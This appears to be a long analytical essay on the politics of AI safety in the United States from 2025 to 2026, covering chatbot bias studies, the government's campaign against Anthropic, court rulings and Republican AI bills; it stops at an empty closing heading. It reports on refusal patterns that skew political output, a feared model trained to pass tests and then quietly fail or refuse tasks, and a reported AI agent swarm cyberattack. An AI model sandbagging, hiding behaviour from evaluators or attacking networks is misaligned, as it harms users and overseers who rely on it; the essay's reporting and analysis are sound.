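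By contrast, Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, found that later training made a small Llama model more balanced. She gave the model 84 unfinished sentences before and after this training. Before it, the model was partisan in both directions, writing that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All would be "a disaster for the American people". Afterward, it responded to both topics in neutral terms and described the arguments on each side of the abortion debate. Tam also found that the partisan patterns were still present inside the trained model and that someone could reactivate them.

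Tam suggests that earlier studies found a left-wing lean because their questionnaires forced models to choose. That can't fully explain the lean, since Americans also saw one in the free-form answers that Westwood and Stray showed them. But her experiment is good evidence that later training doesn't have to push a model left. Phan and colleagues deliberately produced a similar result by giving a small Chinese model extra training on roughly 1,000 prompts, with rewards for treating both sides alike. Its framing score rose from 20.9% to 61.5%.

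All these before-and-after comparisons are limited because "later training" combines many lessons. It teaches a model to follow instructions, be polite and cite evidence, as well as to refuse to help make bombs and to avoid racial slurs. None of the studies isolates the safety part, let alone the part about catastrophic risk. A researcher could do this by training one copy of a model only to refuse help with weapons and another only to avoid bigotry, then comparing their politics.

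The LessWrong critic suggests that in learning to avoid racist rants, the second copy may also learn to "flinch" at mainstream conservative views, because such rants often appear online alongside praise for Trump and links to ordinary Republican websites. None of these studies tested this, but refusals can tilt what a model writes. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), a model refused at least once to write in support of 94 out of 500 claims, but refused to write against only 2 of them. The study didn't sort the claims by party. If a model's training marks more right-wing claims than left-wing ones as harmful, the same pattern of refusals would produce a political slant.

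It is much harder to see how training a chatbot to refuse help with biological or chemical weapons could similarly affect its party politics, because instructions for making such weapons don't usually contain political opinions. Conservatives were reasonable to suspect training against offensive speech, but these studies give them no comparable reason to suspect the training that stops a chatbot from helping to cause a catastrophe.

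### Why people can't agree on "neutral"

Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", and each of the tests uses a different one. For Anthropic, a neutral model helps both sides equally well. OpenAI wants the model not to express opinions of its own. Stray and colleagues look for the answer that opposing groups approve of equally, as long as no other answer would raise one group's approval without lowering the other's.

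Treating both sides equally can conflict with good judgement. Gemini was the most balanced model in the Post's test partly because it offered an argument for conquering other countries, which many people would call a failure of judgement. Equal treatment also works badly when one side has the facts wrong, so Stray and colleagues tested only disputes about values.

The political centre also moves. The LessWrong critic notes that a model defending birthright citizenship would have sounded conventional to most Republicans until recently. A chatbot could become "left-wing" while giving the same answers, because a party changed its views. Even perfect centrism is a political position. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarisation at the University of Michigan, told the Post that "neutrality is only one of the values" people care about, and that she worries more about harm to vulnerable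 groups. A conservative might reasonably reply that the argument about chatbots began with disputes over what counts as harm.

Hall told the Post that people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's views. Stray, however, found that giving both sides lowered approval by less than 10% on average, compared with taking the reader's side, but by 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on shifting police funding to social services. Some people objected to hearing the other side at all. After reading a balanced answer about school vouchers, one participant wrote that there were "not two sides of this coin".

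## The campaign against Anthropic, October 2025 to December 2026

President Trump had already called Anthropic "RADICAL LEFT" and "WOKE" when The Washington Post tested the politics of its AI model, Claude, in June 2026. Dario Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI in 2021, saying that OpenAI was moving too fast with a dangerous technology. Anthropic sells some of the world's most capable AI models and also warns that such models could cause a catastrophe. If conservatives attacked work on catastrophic risk because they mistook it for progressive rules about speech, the mistake should show up in their attacks on Anthropic.

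### A "backdoor" for woke AI

In October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published a talk in which he called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and said that AI companies should be open about what they were building. David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, replied on October 14 that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when a company gets the government to write rules that suit it and burden its rivals. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

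That charge did not concern race, gender or what chatbots may say. Sriram Krishnan, who had designed the July 2025 order on "woke AI" with Sacks, brought in party politics the same week. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports Krishnan's argument that effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had traditionally allied with the left and were angry about losing influence. Krishnan also accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of trying to make law for the whole country through California.

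Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, praised Anthropic as "one of the good guys". Sacks replied on October 20 that the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

The actual disagreement was over who should regulate AI. The White House had backed a ten-year ban on state AI laws because it thought fifty sets of rules would slow innovation. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reports that Anthropic called the ban "too blunt" and endorsed California's SB 53 after the ban failed in Congress. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk and doesn't regulate a chatbot's opinions.

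Anthropic's opposition to the ban did help preserve every state AI law, including Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which Trump's December 2025 order would attack. Sacks can be read more charitably as pointing to this effect, but his word "agenda" implies that Anthropic wanted it, and he gave no evidence that it did. Nearly every Republican senator had also sided with Anthropic on the ban, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1.

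Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture was more serious. A rich company can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than a small one, and a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it. Even 404 Media, which was scathing about Sacks, thought many critics of the industry would agree with him on this. But SB 53 applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and Anthropic said it had proposed an early version of that exemption. A law that exempts startups is a poor way to hold them back, although it could still burden a rival that has just outgrown the exemption.

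Amodei replied on October 21 with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He said that he would prefer a single federal standard but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He praised Trump's AI Action Plan and pointed out that Anthropic was offering Claude to federal agencies for $1. On bias, he cited a study from the conservative Manhattan Institute, which had found Claude less politically biased than most rival models. The institute also publishes City Journal, where Christopher Rufo had suggested that Anthropic's AI was the most left-wing. Anthropic published its own test of even-handedness soon afterwards.

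The campaign also involved personal and commercial quarrels. Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", and he wanted tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) quotes Sacks as saying that the company had chosen to present itself "as a foe of the Trump administration". He denied targeting Anthropic, and the government was still buying Claude.

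### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for the public. They allowed uses such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human's approval.

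Unlike a chatbot's refusals, these limits existed only in the contract, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On February 24, 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

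The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months to phase it out. His post called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" run by "Leftwing nut jobs" who were trying to "STRONG-ARM" the military. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and of "corporate virtue-signaling". He ordered the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military.

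The government had a good argument for rejecting Anthropic's terms, which was that the law and elected leaders should decide how the military fights. Jerry McGinn, who studies the defence industry at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told NPR that contractors don't usually tell the Pentagon how to use their products. Otherwise, he said, "you'd be negotiating use cases for every contract". Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, said in the same NPR story that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred the uses Anthropic feared (*President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, Michigan Public, 2026).

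Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that officials would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to wait on the phone for a supplier during an attack. Michael was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

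Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that current models were too unreliable to use in weapons without human supervision, and that a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". If he is right, a promise to obey the law protects people less than it seems to. Anthropic said the two limits had never affected a government mission, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. These offers are hard to reconcile with Hegseth's claim that Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power" over the military.

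Both limits were about war and civil liberties, not race, gender or offensive speech. A conservative who fears government surveillance could support one of them. Neither was mainly about human extinction, so the dispute is an imperfect test of how the administration regarded catastrophic-risk work.

On the morning of February 27, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company shared Anthropic's "red lines". Hours after the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI may have accepted weaker terms, since Amodei told his staff in a memo that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater". He also blamed Anthropic's treatment on its failure to support Trump, its support for regulation, and its refusal to give up its limits, though he had an obvious interest in that explanation. Still, a rival that had asked for similar limits got a contract, which suggests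 that "woke" referred more to Anthropic's standing with the administration than to the limits.

Some conservatives tied the dispute to older complaints. On March 2, MRC Free Speech America (2026), which campaigns against online censorship, repeated Sacks's charge that Anthropic had hired the Biden officials who wanted to confine AI to a few large companies. Others thought Trump had gone too far. The Wall Street Journal's usually conservative editorial board condemned the ban, as Raw Story's *'Needless display of brute punishment'* (2026) reports.

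### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it. Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief that one designation came under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and the other under 41 U.S.C. § 4713. The first law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems if there is a risk that "an adversary may sabotage" them.

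In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Trump's ban and the § 3252 designation in March 2026. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her reasoning went roughly like this:

1. The Pentagon's four-page justification warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. Anthropic showed that it can't reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government didn't rebut this.
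2. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.
3. This left only the claim that the Pentagon couldn't trust Anthropic, and officials had based that largely on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
4. The government hadn't behaved as if it feared sabotage. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security. On March 4, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote "we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that could help defend computer systems.

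Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She did not order the Pentagon to use Claude, and she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said that the government would probably appeal.

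The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge to the § 4713 designation, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military gets "vital AI technology" during a conflict, according to MeriTalk. At the May hearing, a lawyer for Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could choose not to buy Claude if it didn't meet the Pentagon's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

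On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

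Katsas was persuaded by the fear that Anthropic might alter a model before delivering it. A developer could train a model to behave normally in tests and then refuse a task the developer disapproved of, or quietly fail at it. People who work on catastrophic risk take this possibility very seriously, because nobody can yet inspect a large model and be sure what it will do. The Pentagon's best legal argument was therefore an AI safety argument, in the sense of keeping control of AI systems. But that argument applies to every supplier, so the government needed a further reason to single out Anthropic. Lin found that the reason was the company's public criticism.

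The two rulings conflict less than the headlines did, because they concern different laws and because officials can both have a reasonable fear and want revenge. But Lin saw no real basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model, while the majority in Washington thought the Pentagon had enough basis. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, says the second ruling affirmed Hegseth's main point, that the Pentagon needn't depend on a supplier whose restrictions might interfere with essential operations. CCIA, a technology trade association, calls the ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) because it leaves contractors less certain about what could get them labelled a risk.

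After the September ruling, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and could bar contractors from using it for Pentagon work. Lin's decision still blocked the wider federal ban and Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

Trump had called Anthropic woke in front of millions of people, but by Lin's account the government's lawyers didn't rely on Claude's politics when they defended the designation. The Pentagon's justification mentioned "hidden biases or backdoors", but in a passage about a hostile company controlling military software.

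### The argument that safety means thought control

Conservative writers made the connection to speech much more fully than the government did. In her May column *Anthropic and the Rise of Woke AI*, Harvey (2026) wrote that America couldn't win the AI race by trusting "woke monopolists using 'safety' rhetoric to rig markets". She noted that Anthropic had hired senior Biden officials and the former head of the AI Safety Institute. Amodei had already answered a similar complaint in October 2025, saying that Anthropic hired from both parties and had former senior Trump officials on an advisory council. A company's hiring may reflect its sympathies, but it is poor evidence of how its chatbot answers questions.

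The most complete version of the case is in The Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence*. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic's founders promised guardrails against runaway superintelligence, but nobody can measure whether these guardrails work.
2. What users actually meet is content moderation, which follows principles that nobody voted on.
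3. The word "safety" now does what "misinformation" did during the pandemic. It sounds reasonable, so it hides political choices.
4. People who want to halt AI altogether make everyone else's demands for control over chatbots look moderate.
5. A future Democratic president could press companies to widen their definition of harmful content, through "thousands of small adjustments" that the public would never see.

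The last step is the best argument, and it would be a good one even if everyone at Anthropic were sincerely worried about extinction. As more people get their information from a few chatbots, whoever adjusts those chatbots gains influence over what people believe, and users would struggle to notice. Republicans would be tempted to use that influence as well as Democrats. Trump's own order on "woke AI" used federal contracts to influence what models say.

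The second step is weaker because it generalizes about the whole field from the part ordinary users see. Claude's filters for biology and hacking have nothing to do with opinions, and much of the research on deceptive models never affects a conversation. The Dossier says Claude will balk at subjects such as voter ID laws but gives no transcripts. Refusals were uncommon in a test of political requests, though a critic could fairly object that Anthropic ran the test. The essay also concedes that some people in the field genuinely want to prevent runaway superintelligence, then calls that danger "largely a distraction" but gives little reason to think it isn't real.

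One might have expected people who seriously feared thought control to support Anthropic against the Pentagon. Mass surveillance would be a powerful tool for policing opinion. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei had warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and called for firm limits on how democratic governments use AI. One reader commented under The Dossier's essay that if the Pentagon objected to a ban on killer robots and mass surveillance, perhaps "the problem is people not AI".

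### Export controls in June

In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest models. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Boak, 2026) later described a "temporary ban" on one of the company's more advanced models. The episode concerned foreign rivals more than culture. *Anthropic's Actions Speak Much Louder Than Words* (Sheehan, 2026), a column on the conservative site Townhall, presented Anthropic's conduct as a challenge to American policy as competition with China grew.

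Governments usually control exports of a technology because they think it would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Anthropic had been saying something similar about its own models and had already put filters on Fable to stop people from using it for weapons or hacking. The government and Anthropic both treated the models as dangerous but disagreed about who should decide on access to them.

The dispute also came to look partisan because a Democratic governor was still buying from Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Newsom bets California government on Trump-scrutinized Anthropic AI* reports that Gavin Newsom made Claude available to California's state agencies and local governments while the administration was restricting Anthropic's best models.

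### Coxon's resignation and Trump's "guardrails"

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had trained models at OpenAI for about three years and at Anthropic for a few months. He wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly", that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. The post got more than 150 million views. Another Anthropic employee put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he thought the risk from existing models was low.

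The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, called the resignation "an op". It said Anthropic was losing ground to OpenAI and wanted regulation to eliminate competitors. It suggested that companies like Anthropic dreamed of getting "non-woke, open-source AI models" banned as too dangerous. Its main evidence was that officers of three nonprofits had reposted Coxon within 15 minutes. The same fund had supported all three or their affiliates, with money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

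This shows that the groups calling for AI regulation are closely connected and that some of their money comes from a man with a stake in Anthropic, but not that they planned the resignation. People who work on the same issue often follow each other and react to the same news within minutes. Coxon denied coordinating with anyone. He had also accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, which makes it less likely that he was trying to promote the company before a stock market listing.

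The Daily Wire's writer thought Claude spouted "woke nonsense", but he also described misalignment, in which AI systems develop goals that conflict with human interests, as "the core risk" of the technology. He wanted serious people to put some controls in place, and criticised both conservatives who wanted to do nothing and Democrats who, he thought, wanted total control.

On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He cited AI's growing ability to build its successors and a July cyberattack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. Altman also supported slowing down and said the companies would need the government's help with international coordination.

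Trump answered two days later, writing that the only control or "guardrails" AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country had one. He said his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also called the risks of AI a "hoax".

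Trump gave China and the economy as his reasons. AI investment had supplied much of the growth in his second term, and he told his critics not to "kill the Golden Goose". Vice President Vance instead said it was "a little bit weird" that AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and compared their request to a Trojan horse. He had voiced the same suspicion in Paris nineteen months earlier. It was harder to maintain in September, because Coxon had quit his job at one of those companies and said that it, too, was acting irresponsibly.

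Ten days after Trump's posts, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described a memo circulating in the White House. In it, a political adviser to Trump who didn't work there wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline", and placed Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. The adviser accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and hypothetical future people over the living. "Shrimp" referred to effective altruists who worry about animal suffering.

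The memo had some basis in fact. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, is married to a man who once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety. But she has said she doesn't identify with the term "effective altruism", and her brother denies being a member. The memo also listed beliefs likely to horrify conservatives, such as support for abortion and rights for "digital minds", without directly tying them to Amodei. Even if every link were real, it would have little bearing on whether a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet.

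Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also called for slower development. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies targeted Amodei partly because of his politics. One senior official said aides had advised against a meeting between Trump and Amodei because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

### From "woke" to "doomer"

Accelerationists had used "doomer" as an insult since at least 2023, so the word was not new in 2026. The dated attacks on Anthropic show how the emphasis changed:

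| Date | Speaker | Main charge |
|---|---|---|
| October 14, 2025 | Sacks | "Fear-mongering" for regulatory capture |
| October 20, 2025 | Sacks | An agenda to "backdoor Woke AI" |
| February 27, 2026 | Trump | "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" |
| February 27, 2026 | Hegseth | "Effective altruism" and "virtue-signaling" |
| May 2026 | Harvey | "Woke monopolists" using talk of safety |
| About September 10, 2026 | The Daily Wire | "Woke nonsense", and causing a panic to win regulation |
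| September 14, 2026 | Trump | A "hoax" and a "SICK conspiracy" |
| September 24, 2026 | Memo reported by Axios | An "AI-doom pipeline" |

In and around the White House, the emphasis seems to have shifted from "woke" to "doomer" during 2026. In February Trump attacked Anthropic as woke. In September he and his allies attacked the warnings of catastrophe themselves, and the passages of the memo that Axios quoted don't call anyone woke. The two charges overlapped, however. Sacks complained about fear-mongering six days before he mentioned woke AI, and The Daily Wire was still using "woke" in September 2026. A few prominent statements can't establish how often officials used either word between February and September.

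One likely reason for the shift is that the subject had changed. In February the argument was about a contract, and "woke" was a convenient insult for a company that had defied the president. By September, shortly before an election, millions of people were discussing whether AI might kill them, and calling Amodei woke would not have answered that question.

Some writers linked AI safety with content moderation without necessarily confusing them. They believed that two distinct groups were allied. The Dossier's undated essay treats "doomers" as a separate faction who "provide intellectual cover for the censorship crowd". The Daily Wire likewise presented misaligned AI and leftist control over what chatbots say as two separate dangers.

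The memo also reflected an understanding of its target. It objected to effective altruists' concern for future people and for "possible machine minds", which some of them do have. Explaining that catastrophic-risk research isn't content moderation wouldn't change the mind of someone with that objection.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, fifteen days after calling the risks of AI a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading AI companies. Anthropic signed too, four days after losing in the appeals court. The Accord set December deadlines for companies to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors.

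This differs considerably from the position that the only guardrail AI needs is the president. It also suits an administration that distrusts regulation, because companies can make such promises without Congress passing a law or California enforcing one. The audits could be weak, since an auditor may be reluctant to embarrass the company that hires and pays it. But the administration had removed "safety" from the name of the government's AI institute in 2025, and it was now asking companies, including Anthropic, which Trump had called woke, to create their own safety teams.

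## Conservatives who want AI regulated, and what voters think

Many conservatives want the government to regulate dangerous AI, so the confusion between AI safety and content moderation has not turned the whole American right against AI safety. Some of Trump's most loyal supporters want federal officials to approve advanced models before companies release them, which is stricter than anything in Biden's 2023 order.

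### The vote of 99 to 1

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, who had accused safety researchers of wanting to censor AI, put a moratorium on state AI laws into the Republicans' budget bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) reports that members of both parties then proposed a series of bills to make AI safer or protect jobs.

Republicans held the Senate majority, and Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn led the effort to remove the moratorium. She had negotiated a compromise with Cruz but then abandoned it, saying it could let big technology companies go on exploiting children, creators and conservatives. Cruz voted against his own provision, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium.

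Senators Blackburn and Cruz both thought technology companies treated conservatives unfairly. Cruz took this as a reason to distrust AI regulation, but Blackburn took it as a reason to let states regulate.

The vote is weak evidence of senators' views on catastrophic risk, however. State AI laws also deal with deepfakes, children's chatbots and the copying of singers' voices, and a senator could want to protect those laws without having thought about engineered pandemics. The margin also overstates how much senators agreed, since those who liked the moratorium had little reason to vote for it once it was sure to lose. Republican leaders tried to revive the moratorium later that year, and when they failed, Trump signed his December order against state AI laws.

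### Hawley, Bannon and the family groups

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has one of the clearest proposals on catastrophic risk. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Any developer whose systems crossed a threshold of computing power would have to submit its models for testing before selling them.

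A year later the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about what such systems could do to computer networks (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley also has an older, populist complaint that AI works "against the working man, his liberty and his worth".

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, wants something similar. In May 2026 he and more than 60 other self-described loyal allies of the president published a letter urging the government to test AI models for security and approve them. *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers*, a survey by Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, mentions at least two earlier open letters that Bannon signed and one that the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed. An interviewer on Bannon's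 show, *War Room*, has also talked with Nate Soares about extinction.

Most of the conservative critics of AI whom Media Matters quotes were upset about lost jobs, surveillance, or the electricity and water that data centres use, rather than catastrophe. Megyn Kelly, who talked about an "existential threat" to human life, was an exception. Beck, despite having signed a letter, defended data centres in June 2026 by asking listeners how they would feel about their grandchildren living under an all-powerful Chinese AI.

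Family-policy groups mostly came to AI regulation through concerns about children and chatbots, but at least one has also warned of catastrophic risk. On September 16, 2026, the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, signed a letter to Senate leaders published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories warned that cutting-edge AI could cause a catastrophe and might even threaten humanity's survival. They wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set binding safety standards, and they asked for mandatory independent audits and for Congress to leave states free to add stricter rules.

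The other signatories included the Center for AI Safety's political arm and two liberal-leaning watchdogs, Common Cause and Public Citizen. Someone who thought "AI safety" was a code word for left-wing censorship probably wouldn't sign a letter alongside them.

### Republicans and the bills of 2026

Some Trump officials also changed their minds, or at least their tone, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the administration had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to block state safety laws. By May, according to press reports collected by Media Matters, Sacks was arguing against regulation while Pete Hegseth was pushing for "greater barriers to Mythos-type models". Three months earlier, Hegseth had accused Anthropic of virtue-signalling. On June 2, Trump signed an order asking companies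 to let the government check new models for cybersecurity risks before launch.

In Congress, Republicans helped write several of the main bills:

| Proposal | Republicans behind it | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley | Government testing before release |
| "Kill switch" bill | Nathaniel Moran of Texas | A way for a human to shut a system down |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Jay Obernolte of California | Independent audits and transparency reports |
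| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Celeste Maloy of Utah | Evaluations, and a government power to block dangerous models |

Obernolte wrote the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the bill's audits, and the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* lists four cosponsors, two of them Republicans. The bill grew out of their longer draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft also dealt with content moderation, but only by calling for a study of it, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. A Republican and a Democrat were thus able to address AI oversight and content moderation in one draft while treating them differently.

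These Republicans were a small part of their party, and its leaders were less keen on regulation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and signalled that the House would not act before the election. Trump called the danger a hoax. In Solender's account, neither man objected on grounds of censorship.

Senate negotiators from both parties discussed a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also have overridden state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed over how far to go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). By mid-September there was essentially no chance of passing anything before the midterms, according to *Congress’ AI safety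 window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

In October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, also mention a bill that the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was reportedly working on with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, though a deal seemed a long way off.

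*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on advanced AI by December 4: the SAFE AI Act, a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, and the MONITOR Act from Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Maloy was the only Republican among the main authors it named. Republican support for regulating catastrophic risk was real, but it was thin among members of Congress.

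### Miller's talk to the national conservatives

Geoffrey Miller (2025) argued in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* that most people who campaign on AI safety lean left and neglect possible allies on the right. Miller is a psychology professor and a conservative who thinks that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity. He spoke in September 2025 at the conference, an annual meeting that helped JD Vance become well known. About 1,200 people registered. Other speakers included Hawley on unemployment, Mike Benz on AI censorship, and Russell Vought, who issued the guidance on "woke AI" three months later.

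Miller's argument went roughly like this:

1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, and nobody knows how to control it, so it might exterminate everyone.
2. Many listeners find this too speculative, so suppose that humanity survives.
3. Superintelligence would still ruin education, work, marriage and religion. Students would stop learning, nobody would have a job, people would prefer artificial partners to human ones, and the industry would worship its creation as a god.
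4. Governments should therefore shut down its development worldwide, and the public should treat anyone who builds it as evil.

He put each point in terms his audience already used. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take Americans' jobs and never assimilate. He said that when every family lived on government payments, husbands would no longer be breadwinners and "every mother would become a welfare queen".

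Miller also used the complaint about woke AI. He asked whether AI tutors would teach children Christian and family values or "Bay Area leftist" ones, and told his listeners that they knew the answer. Sacks and Cruz had linked left-wing bias to AI safety in order to attack both, but Miller linked it to the AI industry and concluded that the industry had to be stopped. People who are angry about biased chatbots can evidently disagree about catastrophic risk.

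Miller's answer to the worry about China is less convincing. He said that the United States and China are racing off a cliff, so once both realise this, they can easily agree to stop and neither will be tempted to cheat. That follows only if both governments are sure that superintelligence would be fatal. A government that thought it had even a fair chance of controlling the technology would be very tempted to cheat, so each side would need a way to check on the other.

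Miller posted the text of his talk on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter, Kaj Sotala, liked the aim of working with conservatives but disliked the talk. He pointed out that Miller had demonised much of the AI safety community along with the industry. Miller had listed "Rationalists", a movement whose members did much of the early work on controlling AI, among the people he said wanted to replace religion with a machine god. Sotala expected anyone persuaded by the talk to discount the people who knew most about the problem. Miller replied that regulations and treaties wouldn't be enough without moral stigma, and that technical safety work was often "safety-washing" for companies that kept racing ahead.

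A wider objection to appeals like this is that they make the issue partisan in the opposite direction. Miller ended by urging conservatives to stop "our political enemies" from summoning demons. A Democrat might reasonably conclude that the campaign against superintelligence was not for Democrats. The phrase also fit the industry poorly, since its most powerful advocates in Washington included Sacks and Marc Andreessen, both Trump allies.

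Miller could answer that every audience has its own values and that Kamala Harris had done much the same with the examples in her London speech.

That is fair up to a point, but a speaker can appeal to people's faith and their love of their children without calling the other party the enemy. Miller thought the talk had gone well, judging by the questions and the interest from conservative media, but nobody measured whether it changed any minds.

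### What voters want

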